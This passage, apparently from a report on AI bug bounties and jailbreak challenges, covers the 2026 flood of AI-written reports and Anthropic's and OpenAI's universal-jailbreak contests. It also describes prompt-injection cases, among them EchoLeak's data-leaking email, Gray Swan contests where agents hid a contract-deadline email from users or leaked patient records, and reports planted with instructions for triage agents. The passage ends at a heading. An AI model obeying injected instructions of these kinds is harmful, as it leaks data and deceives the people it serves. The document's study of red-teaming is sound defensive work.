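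Researchers usually can't see earlier reports, so they have to trust a firm that rejects theirs as a duplicate. Firedancer, which has a bounty programme on the cryptocurrency platform Immunefi, must show specific evidence that someone had already reported the issue and that it had acknowledged the report. If it can't, the new report counts as valid and is eligible for the reward. A similar rule for AI bounties would protect researchers against false claims that a jailbreak was already known, but it would not settle an honest disagreement over whether an earlier report describes the same jailbreak.

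### Rating the severity

Severity ratings affect rewards and the order in which engineers fix flaws, and experts can reach different ratings from the same facts. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send a company's confidential data to an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in May, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point scale for software flaws, while the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, scored it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two records and notes that they agree on the main facts: an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, without any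 privileges or any action by the victim.

Microsoft has separate severity tables for AI flaws. Its staff use them as guidelines and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from the car industry. They rated the impact of each attack by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated its likelihood by averaging six factors, including the equipment and expertise an attacker would need and how much the victim had to do. Ten of the 14 attacks rated high, very high or critical.

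The six factors don't include the attack's success rate. An attack that works on Gemini every time and one that works once in a hundred tries could receive the same rating, even though the first would produce a hundred times as many victims. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the real product. Google may have meant that nobody had used them against the public. Whether that makes a flaw less severe is a matter of judgement, because bounties are meant to find flaws before anyone exploits them.

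### Google's first year of AI reports

Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the year after it announced rewards for such reports in October 2023. About one in six, or roughly 23, led the product's team to take some protective measure. Google paid more than $50,000 in total, an average of about $360 per report, including those that earned nothing.

Google said the one-in-six rate was similar to the rate across its reward programmes as a whole. Some of the unsuccessful reports probably described real behaviour that Google had chosen not to reward, because it had excluded jailbreaks and found that many researchers were still working on them and on other subjects outside its scope. These figures come from 2023 and 2024, when people still wrote most reports themselves.

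### The flood of 2026

Writing a convincing report used to take hours, which limited the number submitted. A language model can now produce one in minutes, with a plausible title, a severity rating and an account of an attack that may never have worked. Elastic, a software company whose bounty had usually attracted 600 to 850 reports a year, saw a sharp increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spent most of their time on reports they closed as informative or not applicable, which the company says was already a problem before language models.

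HackerOne dates the change to February 2026. Its head of operations reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) that the third quarter of 2026 had the highest volume on record, 22% above the second quarter and 130% above the third quarter of 2025. Second-quarter volume was therefore already nearly 90% above that of the third quarter of 2025, so most of the increase came early in the year. Lee also reports that the proportion of useful reports is now improving. HackerOne sells triage and has an interest in showing that it copes, but it also publishes the less flattering volume figures.

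The developers of curl, a free tool that many other programs use to transfer data, were among the first to stop paying bounties. They had opened their bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, described this in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project argued that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, but returned to HackerOne within a month, without resuming payments. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026).

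Other programmes made smaller changes. In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced stricter standards of quality and novelty for reports of flaws in the Firefox browser. According to ThaiCERT, by May the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, had paused submissions, and Google had lowered its standard rewards for Chrome. Google asked Chrome researchers for short, reproducible reports and gave extra consideration to those that suggested a fix. In July, GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

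Google's pause on reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software began on 1 October. The company said "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid. Researchers can still report attacks on the software's supply chain, which includes the systems that build and distribute it, and Google is still processing reports it received before October. Markovic reported that Google also suggests its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to the code. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

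Some unwanted reports describe real flaws that others have already reported. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes a statement from May in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI reports had made the project's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplication, because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Lee describes the same pattern on HackerOne, where several researchers run AI scanners over the same public code. If a real flaw is reported 30 times, only one report is useful, but staff still have to read the other 29 to find out that they are duplicates.

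AI tools do find real flaws. In an interview excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg says he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl. An automated tool from the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credited conventional software that checked each finding before submission. He also warned against trusting a language model's own claim to have found a flaw.

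Microsoft has had similar success internally. According to TechRadar, its monthly updates fixed 79 flaws in March 2026, 167 in April, when it began using Anthropic's Mythos model, and 966 in September. The increase shows how much AI can find, but Microsoft's engineers know their own products and can discard false findings before anyone else has to read them. An outsider with the same tool often lacks that knowledge. The tools are also less reliable at repairs. In a test by the password company 1Password, TechRadar reports, 49.3% of AI-written patches left open at least one way to exploit the flaw, so a suggested fix can add to the reviewers' work.

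### Has the flood reached AI programmes?

The programmes that closed or paused mostly pay for reports of flaws in general software, and there is much less evidence about reports on AI systems. Valid AI reports on HackerOne rose by 210% in a year, according to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*. But that figure predates the surge of February 2026 and leaves out invalid reports, which may have grown faster. Splunk, a software company, lists one AI firm among those affected, Winston AI, which temporarily closed its public bounty after poor or automated submissions strained its reviewers. Those submissions could just as easily have been about its website as its models. Splunk also cautions that its figures don't prove that AI caused every increase.

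The largest AI developers have instead kept or expanded their bounty programmes. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty a month after the surge began and raised its security rewards in November. Google left its AI programme open when it paused the open-source one. They would be less likely to do this if their reviewers were in the same position as curl's. But both companies can afford far more staff than a volunteer project, so they might be handling a surge of their own.

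AI systems may attract fewer automated reports than curl does. Anyone can point a scanner at curl's code, while the code and parameters of ChatGPT and Gemini are not public, and a researcher who claims to have hijacked an agent is expected to show the agent misbehaving. But a false claim about a model is harder to dismiss. Curl's maintainers can read the line of code cited in a report and see that the report is wrong. A reviewer at an AI company who doubts an attack with a claimed success rate of 1% would have to watch it fail 299 times to reach the same 95% standard. OpenAI's rule reduces this to five, so its reviewers can reject a bad report within minutes.

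### Would a deposit keep bad reports out?

One proposed remedy is to charge people for submitting. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a programme pays for a report, *R* for the reward, *c* for the cost of writing the report and *d* for a deposit that the reporter never gets back. On average the reporter gains

*pR* − *c* − *d*

The table applies this to three imaginary people who each hope for a $1,000 reward. One sends masses of AI-written reports that cost $2 each and succeed 1% of the time. Another is an honest newcomer who puts in $150 worth of work and succeeds 20% of the time. The last is an experienced researcher who puts in $300 worth and succeeds 60% of the time.

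| Reporter | Average gain with no deposit | With a $20 deposit | With a $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sender | $8 | −$12 | −$92 |
| Honest newcomer | $50 | $30 | −$50 |
| Experienced researcher | $300 | $280 | $200 |

Without a deposit, the mass sender makes about $8,000 from a thousand reports, 990 of which are worthless. Any deposit above $8 would make the mass sender lose money, and any deposit below $50 would still let the newcomer gain on average. A $20 deposit therefore seems to solve the problem.

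A deposit can deter mass senders without deterring newcomers only if all the rewards are similar. Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network, now requires researchers to make a "burn transaction", which destroys a sum of the currency, before submitting a report. It gives no refunds and discards reports that are out of scope or have no proof of concept without replying. Because nobody receives the money, its reviewers don't profit by rejecting reports. But Ethereum pays up to $2,000 for a flaw of low severity and up to $1 million for a critical one. A mass sender who always claims a critical flaw, and has a one in 10,000 chance of collecting the maximum, gains an average of $98 per report. A deposit large enough to stop this sender would exceed the $50 that a newcomer with a $1,000 flaw can expect to gain. Ethereum could charge more for reports that claim a higher severity, but newcomers are the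 most likely to misjudge severity.

The average cost also doesn't show the risk of losing every deposit. With a $20 deposit, the newcomer has a 33% chance of losing $100 and earning nothing from five reports. An experienced researcher can treat that as a business expense, but a student may be unable to pay it, especially in a country where $100 is a week's wages. Refunding deposits for valid reports would help the experienced researcher most, even though the newcomer needs the help more. The average cost of a $100 deposit would fall to $40 for the experienced researcher but only to $80 for the newcomer, who would still lose money overall.

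A deposit also deters only people who know their reports are poor. Lee writes that many researchers on HackerOne didn't realise how much trouble their submissions were causing. Someone who believes a chatbot has found a serious flaw may think the chance of a reward is 50%. They would then expect to gain $478 after paying a $20 deposit, so they will pay it. Losing the deposit may discourage them from sending another report, but the programme still has to deal with the first.

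### Caps, identity checks and automated triage

Curl responded by setting *R* to zero. This removes the mass sender's profit but also turns the experienced researcher's average gain of $300 into a $300 loss, so the project now depends on people who have other reasons to help.

A cap on the number of reports per person does less harm to newcomers. If a programme accepts five a month, the mass sender's average income falls to $40, while someone with one good report loses nothing. It does harm people who find many real flaws, including the operators of careful automated tools such as XBOW's. It also fails if the sender can open a new account after every fifth report.

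Identity checks close that gap and make bans effective. HackerOne now requires them for paid programmes but not for unpaid ones. Researchers who can't produce suitable documents, or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employer that forbids outside work, can still report flaws but can't be paid for them. HackerOne's clients can also set a minimum standard for a reporter's past accuracy, which is harder on beginners than a small deposit would be, because they have no record.

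Automated triage reduces the work of reading reports but doesn't change the reporter's work. HackerOne's AI agents process nearly half of the reports it receives, and they close obvious spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simple cases. In October 2026, HackerOne checked 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Kakavas calibrated Elastic's system on 3,300 real reports and says in *Agents vs. agents* that it costs $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time.

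A system with an 85% agreement rate can still make serious errors. If one report in six deserves acceptance, a program that rejected everything would make the right accept-or-reject decision 83% of the time but miss every real flaw. Elastic's system may do much better, since its decisions may involve more than two categories, but the figure that matters to researchers is how many valid reports it rejects. A triage agent also reads text from strangers, so a dishonest reporter can try to plant instructions in a report, as attackers do in emails.

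HackerOne offers some protection against an agent's mistakes. A person reviews a report that an agent has closed if the researcher comments on it, and the client can reopen the report at any time. An experienced researcher will probably object when a good report is closed within minutes, but a beginner may assume that the agent was right.

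## How do paid jailbreak challenges work?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pay for jailbreaks through challenges, while Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty programme. Each company names a system, writes a list of forbidden questions and offers a prize for a single technique that gets the system to answer them all.

### The rules of a challenge

Suppose a film studio forbids its chatbot to reveal how any film ends. The studio picks ten films and offers $10,000 to the first person who gets all ten endings out of version 3 of the chatbot with a single method. If it offered an open bounty instead, it might receive 500 reports, each describing a hint about one film, and would have to decide which were new, serious and worth paying for.

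The studio pays $10,000 for a method that gets the endings of all ten films on its list, and nothing for a method that gets only one. Someone with 40 ways of getting the same ending wins nothing, so the studio doesn't have to read through endless variants of a jailbreak. By setting these prizes, the studio has also decided in advance how severe it considers each kind of method.

Naming version 3 makes a claim easier to reproduce, because the studio can leave that version unchanged during the contest and run the winning method on it without interference from updates. OpenAI also requires a method to work from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation, so that earlier messages don't affect the result.

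The company running a challenge needs a rule for grading answers, because some may be too vague to count as successful jailbreaks. In a public contest in February 2025, Anthropic had Claude do the grading. Claude compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, and counted it as a successful jailbreak if the two shared enough detail.

Paying only the first winner avoids most arguments about duplicates, because if two people find similar methods, the organiser just has to check who was first. Duplicates are harder to handle in a programme that pays for every new method. Anthropic's permanent programme, for example, pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so its staff must decide what counts as novel.

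Most challenges admit only people whom the developer has invited or vetted. This limits the number of reports, and Anthropic said it kept one of its programmes invite-only for that reason, so that its staff could answer submissions promptly. Vetting also keeps dangerous questions, and any answers to them, among people the developer has checked.

Without agreed rules, a researcher and a developer may disagree over whether a jailbreak happened. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek described such a dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A challenge names the system that must produce the outputs and sets a rule for grading them, which would have settled both points.

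### Anthropic's challenges

In the summer of 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced Anthropic's first challenge, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a defence the company had not yet released. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. By then, Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models.

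The defence was a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could use any technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

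Anthropic opened the new version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

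Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline, partly because the entrant had to change it substantially for some questions, and decided that the other two methods weren't universal. It paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the entrants who had passed every level without qualifying for either, bringing the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total and describes the winners as four teams.

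The automated grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It corrected these errors and regraded two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, but the number of winners stayed at four.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

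In May 2025 Anthropic ran another invite-only programme, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The notice of the move gave no results. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, provided the jailbreaks could draw out information related to biological threats.

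Anthropic's current programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026), has no closing date. It offers up to $35,000 for each novel, universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers apply through a form, sign a confidentiality agreement and join through HackerOne. They then receive the questions and free access to a test copy of Anthropic's latest, most advanced model with its classifiers.

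Anthropic uses an internal scoring guide to decide how much of the $35,000 a researcher gets, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. This is less all-or-nothing than the prototype's ten-question test, but it gives Anthropic more discretion. Researchers can see whether a model has answered the questions, but not how many points the answers earn. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so it can learn from researchers who fail.

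### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series since July 2025, each time for a named model and a single jailbreaking prompt.

| Announced | System | Questions to answer | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | 5 on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
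| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted testers, and everyone had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The first universal jailbreak would earn $25,000, and the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

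OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these prizes but added the condition that the prompt get all ten answers without triggering moderation, OpenAI's checks for forbidden content. This makes the test more like a real attack, since an attacker whose method triggered moderation on every use would soon lose their account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and listed no separate prize for using several prompts. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. On 9 July, OpenAI doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme. It has covered only GPT-5.6 since the GPT-5.5 test ended. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes of scope, so outsiders may not learn when it adds a newer model such as GPT-6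 Astra.

None of these four announcements says whether anyone won an earlier round. We can't infer it from the doubled prize either, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because someone had and it wanted more such reports.

### What it proves when nobody wins

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's prototype test found a universal jailbreak. If each had the same chance *q* of finding one, independently of the others, the formula for repeated tries of an attack also gives the probability that all of them would fail:

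(1 − *q*)¹⁸³

This probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 1.6%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of participants, gives nearly the same answer (3/183, or about 1.6%).

The result is good evidence that the prototype had no easy universal jailbreak. If one participant in ten could have found one, all 183 would have failed only about four times in a billion. The result is much weaker evidence against a jailbreak that few people could find. If one participant in a thousand could have found one, all 183 would still have failed 83% of the time, but about ten out of 10,000 people making the same effort would succeed.

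The 339 participants in the February contest produced one universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, its 183 testers would still have had a 58% chance of finding none. The prototype may well have been stronger, since it refused so much, but the difference between one universal jailbreak and none doesn't establish that.

#### Why the participants are not independent

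The calculation treats the 183 participants as independent trials. But many of them will have read the same papers and tried the same known techniques, and a technique that fails for one person will probably fail for the next. If the 183 had only 20 distinct ideas among them, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound on the chance that a new idea works would be 14%.

Participants also differ in skill. If only ten of the 183 were specialists with any hope of winning, the other 173 failures would provide no evidence about a specialist's chances, and the upper bound for specialists would be 26%. A developer worried about a few expert attackers would learn more from 50 experts than from 500 beginners.

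Invited testers are not a random sample of the people who might attack the system. Some attackers will have less expertise, but others may have more time or inside knowledge. Bounty entrants also have to attack the whole system from outside, whereas the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had much deeper access when it looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed, let it read the reasoning of the internal safety monitors, and switched off selected defences so the institute could test the parts separately.

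A contest without a winner means only that nobody claimed the prize with a method that met the rules. Someone who finds a jailbreak may keep it because it is worth more elsewhere, and a dangerous jailbreak may not be reliable enough to win. For example, a jailbreak that works on 80% of the questions a developer might choose has only an 11% chance of working on all ten questions in a random set, and a 33% chance with a set of five. Some methods that would have failed in OpenAI's earlier contests may therefore win with its shorter list, provided the questions are of similar difficulty.

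#### Time and money

The prototype's testers averaged about 16 hours each over two months. If the chance of success were the same every hour, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, someone working full time for six months would have a 63% chance of finding one. The true chance could be higher, because people learn as they go.

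The February contest shows how much the length of a test can matter. After five days, hundreds of people had failed to pass all eight of Anthropic's levels, but two days later there were four winners. The prize, which Anthropic announced on the third day, may also have played a part. One contest isn't enough to tell whether the winners needed more time or would have given up without the money.

A prize can easily be too small to attract the people most likely to win it. Suppose a specialist could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects to need 300 hours for an even chance of success. The attempt would cost $30,000 in lost income, but a $15,000 prize would be worth $7,500 on average and a $50,000 prize $25,000. A specialist who considered only money should decline both. Specialists can also pursue OpenAI's better-paid security bounty or the $300,000 in prizes at Gray Swan's relaunched contest,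 which Kahn (2026) described in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

Money isn't the only motive. Anthropic opened its public contest without a prize, and over the whole week it paid about $15 per hour of participants' effort. But a developer that relies on curiosity or the desire for recognition can't be sure that the most capable people will take part, or that they will spend the hundreds of hours a difficult jailbreak may require.

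#### Why a new system needs a new test

Test results for one defence don't carry over to its replacement. Anthropic changed the prototype because it was too strict and too expensive, and fixing either problem could have opened a gap that the 183 testers had no chance to find. The underlying model also changes. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so a contest on either model would be a poor guide to the other. OpenAI credits Astra's new safety training with making it more robust.

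Anthropic ran a new test on its next generation of classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The February contest had produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would produce none 63% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the new classifiers are better. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is a stronger argument. It was about one per 200,000 attempts, which Anthropic says is the lowest for any technique it has evaluated.

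Developers can also search for jailbreaks automatically, without waiting for human entrants. OpenAI used automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks while strengthening GPT-5.6's defences, then extended those defences to cover them. An automated search can run for as long as the developer is willing to pay for computing, though it may overlook an approach a person would think of.

### Jailbreaks that are not universal

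A prize for universal jailbreaks excludes narrow ones, which are far more common and can still have large consequences. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on the successor to the prototype classifiers, 4.4% (about 440) succeeded, though few if any of these would have won a contest.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrow jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

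Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Even if Anthropic was right on every point, the lack of a known universal jailbreak had not reassured the government.

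Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

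Only the second question measures universality. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 no matter how many tasks it works on. A narrow jailbreak would earn nothing in a contest for universal jailbreaks, but staff can raise its rating if it reveals, for example, a serious and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 but didn't announce reward amounts. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that buys jailbreaks at prices based on their severity and impact, claims that it held 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks before one made the news. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that claim, and the number alone doesn't show how serious the jailbreaks were.

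Unlike a fixed list of questions, a severity scale requires staff to judge each report separately, and their judgment can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

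## Who looks for these flaws?

People look for flaws in AI systems as a job, for research, to advertise a business or as a hobby. Bounties and prizes are the main income for only some of them, and how each group makes money affects which flaws it looks for.

| Group | How they are paid |
|---|---|
| Full-time bounty hunters | A reward for each accepted flaw and nothing for the rest of their work |
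| Security firms | Customers' fees; a published flaw advertises the firm |
| Academics | Salaries and grants; a published attack helps a career |
| Hobbyist jailbreakers | Usually nothing |
| Contest players | Prizes for the best or earliest results |
| Contracted red teamers | An agreed fee or wage, whether or not they find anything |
| Operators of automated systems | Bounties, and publicity from a high ranking |

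A full-time bounty hunter earns nothing from weeks of work on a system that turns out to be secure, so hunters have good reason to choose targets where they expect to find something. A contracted red teamer is paid either way and can keep testing a system that looks secure. Security firms can accept a poor return on a single flaw. The $5,000 that Parameter Labs received wouldn't pay for much of a team's time, but the news coverage advertised the firm to possible customers.

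Many bounty hunters learned their skills by testing ordinary websites. Justin Gardner, a hunter who spoke on a HackerOne panel, said that companies had connected AI to far more of their business functions in the past year, and that many of the real vulnerabilities come from those connections. For example, an assistant that looks up orders has to check whose orders they are. Ines's bug was a failure of the same kind of check, and HackerOne says valid reports of such bugs have risen by 29% since 2024.

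Academic work can also lead to a business. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter found a jailbreak that got past the safety filters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. This gave them the idea for Gray Swan, a security company they founded that year, according to a translated Forbes profile, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer within a month.

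### Curiosity, fun and concern

The best evidence on motives comes from just before AI developers began to offer bounties. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no qualification beyond high school.

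Most of them attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by a question about what a model would do. Another, asked about the purpose, replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that a clever opponent could quickly break the safeguards of companies that claimed to have AI under control.

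Some had practical reasons. A few already worked in professional red teams, and one interviewee hoped the hobby would lead to a job. Others enjoyed the attention, including one whose post about ChatGPT reached 100,000 people. The researchers borrowed freely from one another and were careful to give credit. A contest that pays only the first winner discourages such sharing, because anyone who shares a half-finished method may help a rival win.

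The study shows that people will attack models without being paid, but it can't show how common each motive is now. OpenAI opened its first bounty three months after the last interviews, so people who came for the money are missing. People who kept their methods secret are also missing, because Inie and colleagues looked for those who shared them openly. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Only four of the 12 women and other non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

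A later interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), found more professional motives among people who study red teaming. They wanted to fill technical gaps, make models safer or help implement regulations, and some were responding to their organisations' priorities. The contrast is only weak evidence that the hobby has become a profession, because the two studies interviewed different kinds of people.

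### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. It opened in September 2024 with a jailbreaking championship, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertised $40,000 in bounties for it. Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that players could jailbreak some open-source models from Chinese developers within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever players could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who turned out to be good at it. About 15,000 people eventually joined the Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service.

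Gray Swan has since published papers on two large contests in which players attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and players had to get it to reveal another patient's records. They could type their attacks directly or, in some scenarios, hide them in material the agent would read. The organisers gave prizes for speed and the total number of successes, among other things. Players got every model to break its rules in every type of task.

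*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in late 2025 that allowed only indirect prompt injection. In nearly all of its 41 scenarios, players also had to hide the attack from the agent's user. In one, they had to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline without suspecting anything.

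| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Indirect injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |

The two contests used different models and rules, so their similar success rates don't show that agents were equally vulnerable in both. In the later contest, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Players had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. They could read the agent's earlier conversation, they knew exactly which action to aim for, and some developers had switched off their extra filters at the organisers' request.

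Gray Swan repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In October, Gray Swan began a larger version, IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Players attacked agents running in the kind of software that real products use to connect models to tools, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

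### Has the pool of capable people shrunk?

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. Anyone could try to fool a chatbot by typing to it, but an attack on an agent may require a prepared website or an image on a forum, and setting up a realistic test takes much more technical skill. The Arena's community hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said it "definitely would be shrinking" if the company had not worked to keep people involved.

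Fredrikson has a commercial interest in saying so. According to Forbes, the leading AI developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, and the company uses data from the Arena to train two products, an automated attacker called Shade and a protective filter called Cygnal. If skilled people are scarce, customers have more reason to pay for access to them or for software that replaces them. But Gray Swan also advertises the size of its community, so his admission that the community is hard to maintain is partly against his interest.

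The fall from almost 2,000 participants to 464 seems to support him, but the prize pool fell by the same proportion. Both contests offered about $86 per participant, so the smaller turnout may reflect the smaller prizes. At that rate, IPI Black would attract about 3,500 people. A much lower turnout would be better evidence that technical difficulty is keeping people away, though two earlier contests are too few for a reliable prediction.

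The best players may also have left the public contests for better work. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. Someone who moves to these arenas may disappear from public leaderboards while spending more time on attacks than before.

Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even in a non-technical subject, could probably become competent without years of experience. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which participants without specialist training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to do better. However, that experiment tested chatbots, and Fredrikson says agents are harder to attack. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) summarises interviews in which practitioners said they learned the craft by doing it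 and by sharing what they found. Newcomers may therefore depend on experienced people continuing to share their methods.

### How concentrated are skill and earnings?

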